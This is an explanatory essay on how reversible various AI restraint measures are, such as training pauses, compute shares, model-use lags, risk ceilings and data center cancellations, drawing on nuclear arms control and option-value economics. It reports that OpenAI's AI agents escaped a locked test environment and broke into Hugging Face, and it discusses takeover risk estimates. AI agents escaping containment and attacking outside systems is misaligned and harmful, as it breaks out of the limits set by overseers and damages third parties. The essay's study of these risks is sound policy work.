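# What makes an AI restraint measure reversible or irreversible

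## AI restraint measures and what they hold back

An AI restraint measure is a decision by a developer or a government to limit frontier AI development or deployment. "The frontier" refers to the most capable AI systems at a given date and to the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Examples of restraint measures include a company holding back a finished model for six weeks and a government forbidding new data centers. A launch delayed by a late chip delivery doesn't count, because nobody chose the delay.

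Campaigners asked for a pause on large AI experiments as early as 2023, but no leading developer stopped. Some began to hold back in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After that, people argued less about whether anyone would slow down and more about how to do it and whether a company that did could speed up again.

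### From the site to the customer

A frontier developer first needs a site with land, a building and a very large electricity supply. The developer or a cloud company fills the building with specialised chips ordered from a small number of suppliers. Chips, data centers and electricity together make up the developer's compute. Researchers and engineers use that compute for training runs, the computations that produce or improve a model. In the long first stage, pretraining, the model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. The company tests the result, releases it and runs it for customers, which the industry calls inference. It then uses money from customers and investors to buy the next site and the next chips.

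A new model can shortcut this chain because it is useful to its makers before any customer sees it. It can write code and run experiments for the next model. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites research Anthropic published in June, which reported that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code going into the company's codebase. The industry uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems taking over the design and training of their successors, and most of the proposals of 2026 target that loop.

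Delaying a release acts at the customer's end of the chain, so it costs the developer sales but leaves every earlier stage running. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, made roughly this point in September. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A release delay does little about the short cut unless the company also keeps the model from its own researchers. Anthropic did that with one frontier model by delaying its internal use, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

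Stopping a training run, or capping its size, holds back the next model but leaves the developer with its chips, staff and existing customers. Limiting the share of compute that goes to research holds the next model back less, because research continues on fewer chips, and the developer can earn money by using the rest for inference. A developer can also limit how many people work on new models. Late in 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

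Cancelling a data center or not ordering chips takes effect only when the site would have opened or the chips would have arrived. It then reduces the computing available for all uses at once, including serving customers. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, objects to a proposed ban on AI data centers because, although the ban would slow AI research, it would also take away computing that people could have used on other problems.

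As a first guess, a measure is probably harder to undo the further upstream it sits, but its position alone doesn't determine how reversible it is. A developer that delays a release still has the model, while one that cancels a data center has no building and may have lost the electricity to someone else. But customers who leave during a release delay may not come back either.

### Who can impose restraint

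A developer can take any of these steps on its own. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes two ways of doing so. A company "burning a lead" uses some of its lead over rivals to do safety work, which it can do only until they catch up. A company "dropping out of the race" slows or stops even though its rivals will pass it, and the danger from the companies that continue remains.

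A government can act alone to restrain companies within its jurisdiction, as the US government did in the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. Carlsmith thinks governments also have significant leverage because frontier developers depend on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. He is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones because a state already has institutions that can enforce rules on its own companies, and no equivalent body exists above states.

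A joint pause by rival developers raises a legal problem because it looks much like the agreements to compete less that antitrust law exists largely to prevent. A writer in Lawfare argues that real and perceived uncertainty about the law discourages safety collaboration, and that a coordinated pause raises this problem most acutely. The same article cites a market-leading developer that expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked Washington for a "limited" antitrust exemption, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed a joint body to set safety standards, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urges the developers to go further and immediately negotiate a common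 pacing framework that third parties can verify.

### Four ways to pace the frontier

The most detailed list of measures comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look*, the group's larger plan, *AI 2040*, calls for a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, contains four options for the United States to act without China. The group thinks the US government could start on them with little setup time.

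The simplest measure is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and to leave any excess idle. The pause is meant as a stopgap. Companies might generate training data early and save it, and engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models, but nobody could do frontier training.

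Minimum compute shares are meant to last longer. In the project's example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since most projects are probably some of each. The publication requirement makes this less of a problem, because a company that must publish its code and results gains little from counting capabilities work as safety research. It pays for all the compute, and its competitors get the benefit. The project's model still includes some leakage. It assumes the safety share advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective research share is about 10%.

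Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check these shares. The companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data, since otherwise a friendly customer could do the research and hand it back. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do no harm if companies wasted all of it, and rise once the publication rules worked. The government would use regular measurements of frontier capabilities to decide whether to tighten or loosen the shares.

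A third proposal restricts the tools used for AI research rather than compute. Companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The public would then probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. The rule's effect depends on how fast self-improvement turns out to be. If AI help matters little, working with older models would slow research only a little, so people who doubt the danger may accept the rule. Its main weakness is enforcement, because auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The paper recommends that governments choose either the lag or the compute shares, not both. Anthropic has since adopted a shorter lag, waiting 14 days before it uses a new model's output to improve later ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta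 lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

The paper's preferred option, if a government could run it competently, is a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the government would keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit. In the paper's illustration, the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75% at full speed, and the ceiling lowers it to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the paper translates this into a limit of roughly 1% per company per month, which the paper describes as enormous compared with the risk allowed in aviation, where US regulators tolerate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. (Three companies at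 1% per month reach about 40% in a year and a half if the risks are independent.)

A risk ceiling would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. But it depends on judgment, so companies would press the assessors to find them harmless, and a hostile government could use a risk estimate against a company it disliked far more easily than it could use a compute share that applies equally to everyone.

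None of the four measures requires anyone to give up a site or a chip, and customers keep paying under the pause and the compute shares. That should make resuming fairly easy. The authors rely on this, because they would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. For long international agreements, they worry instead that resuming could be too fast, because compute held back from research could drive a very fast burst of progress once the agreement collapsed.

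### What the industry asked for, and the president's answer

Employees of the leading developers published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it with 1,224 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI. By one rough count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The signatories ask the US government to support work with other countries on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI systems do much of the research themselves. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They appeal to the government because, they say, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

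The Institute for Progress complained that "pacing" can mean a great many things. Its own version would specify in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and would give a company reasons to move compute and talent into serving customers or into safety research only if it crossed that threshold. Under this definition, AI could improve much faster than it does today and still count as paced.

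On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would block such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He insists that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks even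 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor, and he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, as Diario TI summarises. He presents Anthropic's own delays as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company can still reverse them. Critics consider this too little. The embedded evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Representative Greg Casar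 and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

President Trump refused any general slowdown within days of the September essay. He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He wanted to keep the American lead over China and said "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His own administration had held up individual models that same summer, so he was rejecting a slowdown of the whole industry. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, told the companies that they were free to slow down by themselves and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

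Sacks is largely right that the law lets a company delay its own model whenever it likes. But the signatories are more worried that a company that slows down alone will lose ground to less cautious rivals, and Trump fears the same for the country. A company or country that may have to resume development therefore wants to know, before it stops, what it can get back. People who want to slow down have a similar worry about continuing, because nobody could call back an AI system that had escaped human control.

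## Five questions that decide how reversible a measure is

Whether a pause is reversible depends on which losses one counts. A developer that stops a training run in March can resume it in April, but it may have lost its lead to rivals that kept working, and an engineer who disliked waiting may have taken another job.

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, also complains that the literature on decisions defines reversibility poorly. He proposes defining it as the ability to maintain and restore a system's functions. On this definition it comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility only at the far end. Where a choice falls depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and whether anything can replace what is lost. Pols (2017) finds that writers on the subject generally call a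 change irreversible only if it lasts a long time, is extremely costly or impossible to revoke, and destroys or impairs something irreplaceable.

Whether a replacement will do depends on whether people value the thing itself or what it does. A company that gives up a thousand chips and later buys a thousand equally good ones has lost nothing it cares about. A research team is harder to replace, since new people with the same qualifications may not work together as well.

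### Revoking a decision and reversing its effects

Verbruggen treats revocability as a property of an action and reversibility as a property of the system that the action affects. A developer revokes a restraint measure by withdrawing the order, but it has reversed the effects only once whatever the order stopped is working again. For example, a chief executive can revoke the cancellation of a data center with an email, but the data center would still have to be built.

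Revoking a measure sometimes takes longer than resuming the work it stopped. When export controls made Anthropic suspend two models, it still had the models and the computers to run them, but it lacked permission. Laws can take even longer to revoke. In *Reversing*, Buckley (2012) argues that parliamentary systems seem better able to undo bad laws than the American presidential system, with its separation of powers, and that bad court rulings might be even harder to undo because judges follow precedent. A US developer that supports a federal limit on its own work therefore can't count on Congress to remove the limit once it has served its purpose.

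Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time flows. If nobody did research in March, for example, that month can't be recovered. He then distinguishes two more useful meanings. The first is about the value of staying flexible while the future is uncertain, which economists call option value. The second is about losses that are different in kind, perhaps unique, so that having more of something else doesn't make up for them. Manson (2007) instead distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement.

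Most restraint measures raise the question of irreversibility in the economic sense. A data center can physically be rebuilt, but it is unclear whether anyone will pay for it and wait. People on both sides of the argument also fear losing something unique, in Sunstein's sense. Some fear losing control over an escaped AI system, and others fear losing the lead over China. Because neither group is talking about cost, a lower estimate of the cost of restarting won't persuade them.

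### The questions

Someone who wants to know how reversible a particular measure is can ask:

1. What has to come back: the activity, the asset, or the position relative to rivals?
2. How long will that take?
3. What will the restart cost?
4. What will still be missing after the activity has fully resumed?
5. Whose consent does the restart need?

The activity is the work, such as training a model or serving customers. The asset is whatever makes the work possible, such as a model, a chip, a site or a team. The position is where a developer or country stands relative to others, such as the length of its lead. Two people may agree on every fact about a pause but disagree about whether it was reversible because they are thinking of different items on this list.

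The activity's restoration time is the time from the decision to end a measure until the activity is back at its earlier level. The restart cost is the one-off expense of getting the activity going again. In *Reversal Costs*, Mielniczuk and Pi (2016) use the similar term "reversal costs" for the cost of undoing any decision. They think scholars have neglected this cost, although it figures in the background of all decision-making. The residual loss is whatever is still missing when the restoration time ends, such as a customer, a team or part of a lead.

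Consent is a separate question because a developer can stop by itself but may need others to agree before it can resume. It may need a regulator to lift an order, a supplier to sell it chips, a utility to connect a site, and customers and staff to come back.

### How arms control grades reversibility

Diplomats have worked on the same problem with nuclear weapons for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of these weapons, doesn't mention irreversibility. Governments adopted it as a principle for disarmament at the 2000 NPT Review Conference, but they didn't agree on what it meant. According to a working paper for the NPT Review Conference, the word first appeared in an agreed final document that year.

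*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), written for VERTIC, a London research centre on verifying treaties, tries to define irreversibility. It starts with the dictionary, where an irreversible act is one that nobody can undo. No disarmament meets that definition, because a state that scraps its bombs still has people who know how to build them. Cliff and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no definition with a scale based on the cost and difficulty of rearming. Wilton Park (2023), a British centre that hosts diplomatic conferences, also found it difficult to conceive of a state that could not rebuild its weapons programme.

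The scale has five levels, each leaving a state with more to rebuild than the one before. At the lowest level, the state takes its warheads apart and stops making uranium and plutonium for weapons. At the second, it also destroys the pits, the metal cores of the warheads. At the third, it destroys its stocks of weapons-usable material and lets inspectors monitor all its nuclear plants. At the fourth, it gives up the plants that could make such material, including civilian ones. At the fifth, it has no nuclear facilities, not even power reactors.

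A state that has only moved its warheads from missiles into nearby storage could put them back within hours or days. At Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, technicians disabled equipment in ways meant to delay a restart by around a year. Cliff and colleagues consider this hardly irreversible. A state that removes some of the warheads from a missile can also put them back, so the negotiators of START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range weapons, limited how many such removals each side could count toward its reductions.

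The effect of closing a plant also depends on how much the state has stockpiled. Closing a pit factory is a major setback for a state with no pits in storage, but it hardly matters to one with a warehouse full of them. Similarly, canceling a data center could stop a developer whose next model depended on it, while a developer with spare data centers can carry on.

Later work brought time into the definition more explicitly. In 2018 an international partnership on disarmament verification proposed four criteria: the cost, difficulty and time of rebuilding, and the chance that others would notice. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, describe that proposal and then measure a step's technical difficulty by the estimated time to reverse it. They normally define reversal as the production of ten or more weapons.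 They call the number somewhat arbitrary, but an estimate of time has no meaning without some such target. A claim that a developer could restart "in a week" needs the same precision, because it might mean that the first chips are running by then or that the whole run is back at its earlier speed.

Mayhew and colleagues concede that legal, political and economic barriers can matter at least as much as technical ones and are harder to express in months. Governments have kept working on the problem, and Wilton Park (2024) held another conference on technical, legal, normative and political criteria, with the aim of preparing a submission to the 2026 NPT Review Conference.

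Attempts to draw a sharp line between reversible and irreversible measures have gone badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency can stop inspecting nuclear material that has become "practically irrecoverable", but it has never formally defined the phrase, and consultants in 1989 failed to settle what "uneconomic to recover" would mean in practice. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* complains that irreversibility has acquired an almost totemic importance among disarmers. It contrasts Isaiah's line about beating swords into plowshares with the prophet Joel's call to do the reverse. This is a fair objection to promises of permanence, but it has less force against estimates of how many months rearmament would take.

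Arms controllers usually want a measure to take many months to reverse, while a developer that holds back usually wants to be able to reverse it quickly, so that it can resume if a rival pulls ahead. Both benefit from knowing in advance how long reversal would take. Cliff and colleagues think predictability is arguably the most important benefit of strong irreversibility measures, since a state that can estimate how long rebuilding would take can also estimate the threat.

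### Adding up the loss

Two sums bring the answers together:

total loss = (loss per month × months in force) + restart cost + residual loss

delay suffered = months in force + restoration time

The loss per month is what the developer gives up while the measure lasts, minus whatever it saves or earns instead. A developer that pauses training and uses the chips to serve customers loses less than one that leaves them idle. The months in force are counted from the start of the measure to the decision to end it. Work missed after that decision, while the activity is resuming, counts toward the restart cost. Otherwise, losing a site that takes two years to regain would look no worse than a short pause.

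Two hypothetical measures each last one month. One pauses a training run that takes a week to restart. The other cancels a data center site that was about to open and would take 24 months to regain. The run and the site are each worth $100 million a month to the developer. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| | Training pause | Site cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Months in force | 1 | 1 |
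| Restoration time | 1 week (about 0.25 months) | 24 months |
| Delay suffered | 1.25 months | 25 months |
| Loss while in force | $100 million | $100 million |
| Work missed during the restart | $25 million | $2,400 million |
| Other restart expenses | $5 million | $100 million |
| Residual loss (customers who don't return) | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total loss | $150 million | $2,800 million |

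Each order stood for a month, yet the second delay is 20 times as long as the first. Nearly all of the difference comes from the restoration time. Even if the developer that cancelled the site had changed its mind the next morning, restoration would have taken almost as long. The dollar figures, unlike the delays, depend on the assumed value of a month's work.

Suppose the developer that paused training was three months ahead of its closest rival, and the rival kept up its pace. The developer comes out of the pause one and three-quarter months ahead. Restarting the run doesn't restore the lost five weeks, which the developer can regain only by improving its models faster than the rival does. Putting a price on this loss is mostly guesswork, and Verbruggen warns that cost-benefit analysis works for simpler choices but falters where the trade-offs are not about money. It seems better to list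 such a loss next to the total than to include it in the sum.

### Where the answers pull apart

Suppose a developer holds back a finished model for three months, and in the second month a rival releases a better one. The developer can still release its model at any time and at almost no expense, so the activity and the asset are both fully recoverable. But many customers wanted the best model available and have signed up with the rival, and the developer can't make them return. If the rival had released nothing, the developer would have lost some sales and little else. A developer therefore can't know the residual loss when it decides to wait, because the loss depends on what others do in the meantime.

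A joint measure can also stop an activity while protecting the relative positions of everyone in it, provided that nobody outside it catches up. If all the leading developers stop for six months, they all lose six months of work, but their order may stay roughly the same. Mayhew and colleagues describe a similar situation among disarmed states. They think the strongest sanction against a state that rearms is the prospect that others will rearm too, which would make any advantage short-lived.

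Leaving chips idle is a highly reversible measure. The owner keeps the chips, can switch them back on without anyone's consent (unless a government ordered the stop), and loses mainly the time they sat unused. Some of the lost progress may even be recovered. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that a pause on large training runs builds up an "overhang", because chips keep improving and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ends, the same money would buy a much larger run. Progress would then be faster than it would have been without the pause, but wouldn't fully make up the lost ground. The argument rests on illustrative curves, not a measured case, and it concerns a cap on everyone. A developer that stops alone can also benefit from the better methods if others publish them, but its rivals will have been using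 them all along.

A developer that destroys its chips cannot undo the destruction, but by Verbruggen's definition it may be able to reverse the effect, because new chips will do the same work. Whether it can depends on how soon a supplier will deliver and whether the supplier is willing to sell. Cliff and colleagues found that disabling a plant can similarly amount to destroying it, because some ways of disabling a plant make it easier to build a new one than to repair the old one. Destroying chips under an international agreement would constrain a country that has to import them much more than one with its own chip factories.

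Revealing a secret is harder to reverse. A developer may have to show outside inspectors how it trains its models in order to prove that it has stopped. When the pause ends, it can resume training at once, at almost no cost, but it can't make the inspectors forget what they learned. Cliff and colleagues cite two arms control scholars who point out that a state can destroy documents about weapons, but can't erase what weapons designers know without gross violations of human rights. The developer can still use its training methods, and loses only the advantage of exclusive knowledge. That loss may shrink with time, because a training method probably becomes less valuable as better ones replace it.

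Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the problem by limiting what they learn. When the United States bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads for use as reactor fuel, American monitors stayed out of the rooms where technicians took the warheads apart. They measured radiation between later stages and watched the dilution of the uranium. In a separate project with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the two countries designed a device that gave only yes-or-no answers to three questions: whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The project ended before the parties had agreed on how inspectors could be sure that nobody had tampered with the device. Inspections can in principle avoid disclosing secrets, but they then provide weaker proof. Rules that make companies publish their safety research, as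 the AI Futures Project proposes, would instead disclose secrets deliberately.

A temporary law ends unless a majority acts to continue it, so it looks like the most reversible measure a government can take. The US-Soviet Interim Agreement from the SALT I talks, for example, froze the number of land-based missile launchers for five years. Cliff and colleagues call it far from irreversible, since both sides presumably kept their factories ready to start again. However, a limit can outlast its legal basis. The US Senate never ratified the follow-up treaty, SALT II, but both governments declared that they would comply with it anyway, and President Reagan gave it up only in 1986.

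If a legislature renews a one-year ban on large training runs nine times, the result is a ten-year ban, which is harder to reverse than a one-year ban. Mayhew and colleagues report a similar argument about nuclear testing, that the longer a state goes without testing, the harder it becomes to resume, until the state would have to reinvent the capability rather than restart it. In the loss sum, the restart cost and the residual loss therefore grow with each month the measure is in force. A pause that is easy to reverse after one month may be very hard to reverse after sixty, even if each month looked the same as the one before.

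Companies would also react to the renewals they expect. A developer that is sure the ban will end after a year has reason to keep its site and its training staff. If it expects renewals to extend the ban to ten years, it may give up both in the first few months. If the ban then expired on schedule, the developer would be allowed to train models again but would lack the site and staff to do it.

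## Why reversibility changes the decision to hold back

An AI developer that can restart easily has reason to stop on weaker evidence than one that can't. Economists worked out why in the 1970s while studying whether to build on wild land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, complained that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out their model in its simplest form. An owner can develop a tract of land now, or leave it alone and decide again in a second period. Nobody can undo the development. The owner doesn't yet know what the wild land will be worth, but will find out before the second decision. An owner who develops now is stuck with the result, while one who waits can pick whichever use turns out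 better. Waiting therefore carries an option value:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E stands for the expected value, the average over what might happen. The first term is what the owner expects from learning before choosing, and the second is what the owner expects from settling on one use in advance. The first term can't be smaller than the second, so the option value is never negative, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, just used the averages.

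Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in a 1994 book. In their version, a firm can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Waiting is like holding a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Fisher showed that the two models are formally equivalent.

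The argument applies to AI only if three premises are true: nobody knows whether the next stage of AI development is dangerous, waiting will bring information about the danger, and a developer can undo a pause but not the harm from continuing. If all three are true, a pause is worth more than comparing the average outcomes of pausing and continuing suggests.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the next stage of AI development has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A developer that continues gains 100 if the stage is safe and loses 400 if it is dangerous. A developer that pauses first learns which it is. If the stage is safe, a developer that made a reversible pause resumes and gains 90, because the delay reduces its gain by 10. After an irreversible pause, it gains only 40, because it has lost its site, its staff or its lead. If the stage is dangerous, the developer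 stays stopped and gets 0 after either kind of pause.

| | AI is safe (90%) | AI is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Reversible restraint | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Irreversible restraint | 40 | 0 | 36 |

Reversible and irreversible restraint protect equally well against the danger. They differ only in what the developer gets back if there was no danger, and that difference is enough to change the best choice.

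Continuing and holding back are worth the same at the break-even probability p. For reversible restraint, 100(1 − p) − 400p = 90(1 − p), so p = 10/410, or about 2.4%. For irreversible restraint, 100(1 − p) − 400p = 40(1 − p), so p = 60/460, or about 13%.

Reversibility therefore changes the decision to hold back only when the probability of harm is between 2.4% and 13%. At 1%, the developer should continue whether or not restraint is reversible. The AI Futures Project's illustrative figure for an AI takeover if development continues at full speed is 75%, which would justify holding back even if the developer could never recover most of what it gives up. The range is lower when the harm is worse. If the loss is 4,000 instead of 400, the break-even points fall to about 0.25% and 1.5%, and a 10% probability justifies even irreversible restraint.

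A developer often can't tell in advance whether a restraint will be reversible. In the example, pausing is still the better choice if the pause has more than about a 31% chance of being reversible.

### What a pause has to teach

The example assumes that the pause reveals whether AI is safe. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. If the developer learns nothing and resumes anyway, it gets 90 when AI is safe and −400 when it isn't, for an average of 41, which is worse than never having paused. The difference between 41 and 81 is the option value, which comes entirely from learning.

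A pause may still be worthwhile even if it would expose only some of the dangers. If it never raises a false alarm, it is better than continuing as long as it would expose at least 22.5% of them.

A pause can also help by making AI safer, even if nobody learns how dangerous it was before. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, argues that delay is better only if one expects to decide with better information or expects the action itself to improve. It also warns that a delay may miss an important opportunity. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, similarly finds that extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to produce protection.

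The second premise has a harder problem. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which the information arrives whether or not the owner develops the land. This assumption fits AI badly, because although researchers can learn some things during a pause by testing existing models, they may not discover how a stronger model behaves until somebody builds one. A halt to training would then prevent some of the learning that was supposed to justify it. Delaying the release of a finished model has an advantage here, because researchers can test the model throughout the delay.

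### When neither choice can be undone

The third premise is that only continuing is irreversible. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when people spend money on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Climate policy has irreversibility on both sides. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but a country that builds expensive equipment to cut emissions can't get its money back if the danger proves smaller than expected. Waiting to emit and waiting to spend therefore both have some option value, and the theory alone doesn't determine which has more.

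People who fear China's progress can use Arrow and Fisher's argument with the roles swapped. They can argue that if a lost lead won't return, pausing AI development is the irreversible step, and continuing keeps the choice open because a country that is ahead can still stop later. This is why, in the example, irreversible restraint is worse than continuing when the danger is 10%.

Publishing a model's weights is probably the clearest example of an irreversible alternative to holding back. Weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that serves a model only from its own computers can withdraw it within hours of finding a problem. Once it publishes the weights, other people can share their copies or retrain them to remove the safeguards, and the developer can't retrieve them. A developer that keeps the weights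 private can still publish them later. It may lose some users to a rival that publishes first, but its choice is otherwise close to the original case of the wild land.

Training a more capable model and keeping it in-house falls in between. The developer can switch the model off if it notices the danger in time and the model hasn't escaped. If the developer could rely on this, continuing would be reversible too, and there would be less reason to pause. But in the example, continuing is better than the reversible pause only if the developer would stop the harm in more than 77.5% of the dangerous cases. The attack on Hugging Face makes that much confidence hard to justify.

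### The debate on when to pause

If a pause is most valuable when people learn the most from it, its timing matters as much as its length. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises a 2023 debate about pausing AI among people who all considered AI dangerous. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause starting immediately, although thousands of people had signed a letter asking for one. Companies would probably need six months to prepare their next large model anyway, and chips would keep improving during the pause.

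Some participants preferred a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to experiment on. It would last slightly less than the lead over the closest rival. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for almost two years and still be first. But people may not know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead is. Supporters answer that both estimates should be very conservative, so the pause would start earlier and be shorter than the ideal.

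Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that progress in countries outside the pause would set a deadline for ending it. As those countries caught up, political pressure would make it hard to lift the pause gradually. Matthew Barnett worried instead that a pause might never end. David Manheim, who favoured regulation, became convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. If he is right, evidence should eventually bring the two sides closer, and there is some benefit to keeping both choices open until then.

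### Bostrom's late, short pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the most detailed case for waiting to pause. It counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left on average. He estimates that they would have about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it at once therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

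This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay, the best wait in his simplest model is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the logarithm is negative, the best wait is zero. With an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives no wait if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, about eight months at 10%, two and a half years at 50%, and 15 months at 90%. The wait is shorter at 90% than at 50% because faster research takes less time to bring the risk down to the point where further delay isn't worthwhile.

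Bostrom then drops the assumption that research progresses steadily. He expects safety work to speed up sharply once developers have AGI, or artificial general intelligence, because they can study the actual system and use it to help. The fastest gains might last weeks to months, followed by perhaps a year of slower but still rapid progress. In his models, the best course is therefore often to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, takes from the paper that a pause might make sense at the very end but is risky.

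In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This is the option-value argument again. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results, a condition that also applies to real pauses.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire, several of which would make it harder to reverse. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. An overhang could build up during a ban and make the restart dangerously fast. A brief moratorium could also become permanent.

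Other items on the list concern what happens during the pause. AI work could move to less cooperative states, into secret programmes, or into the military through a national security exemption. Governments might add paperwork without reducing the danger, or build a system of control that remains after it is no longer needed. Countries might accuse each other of cheating. A recession could make politics more hostile, and the world would stay exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced. Even a failed campaign for a pause could discredit the people who gave the warning, radicalise some of their supporters, and lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers. Bostrom calls these outcomes plausible but gives no probabilities, so we can't conclude from the list that a pause would do more harm than good.

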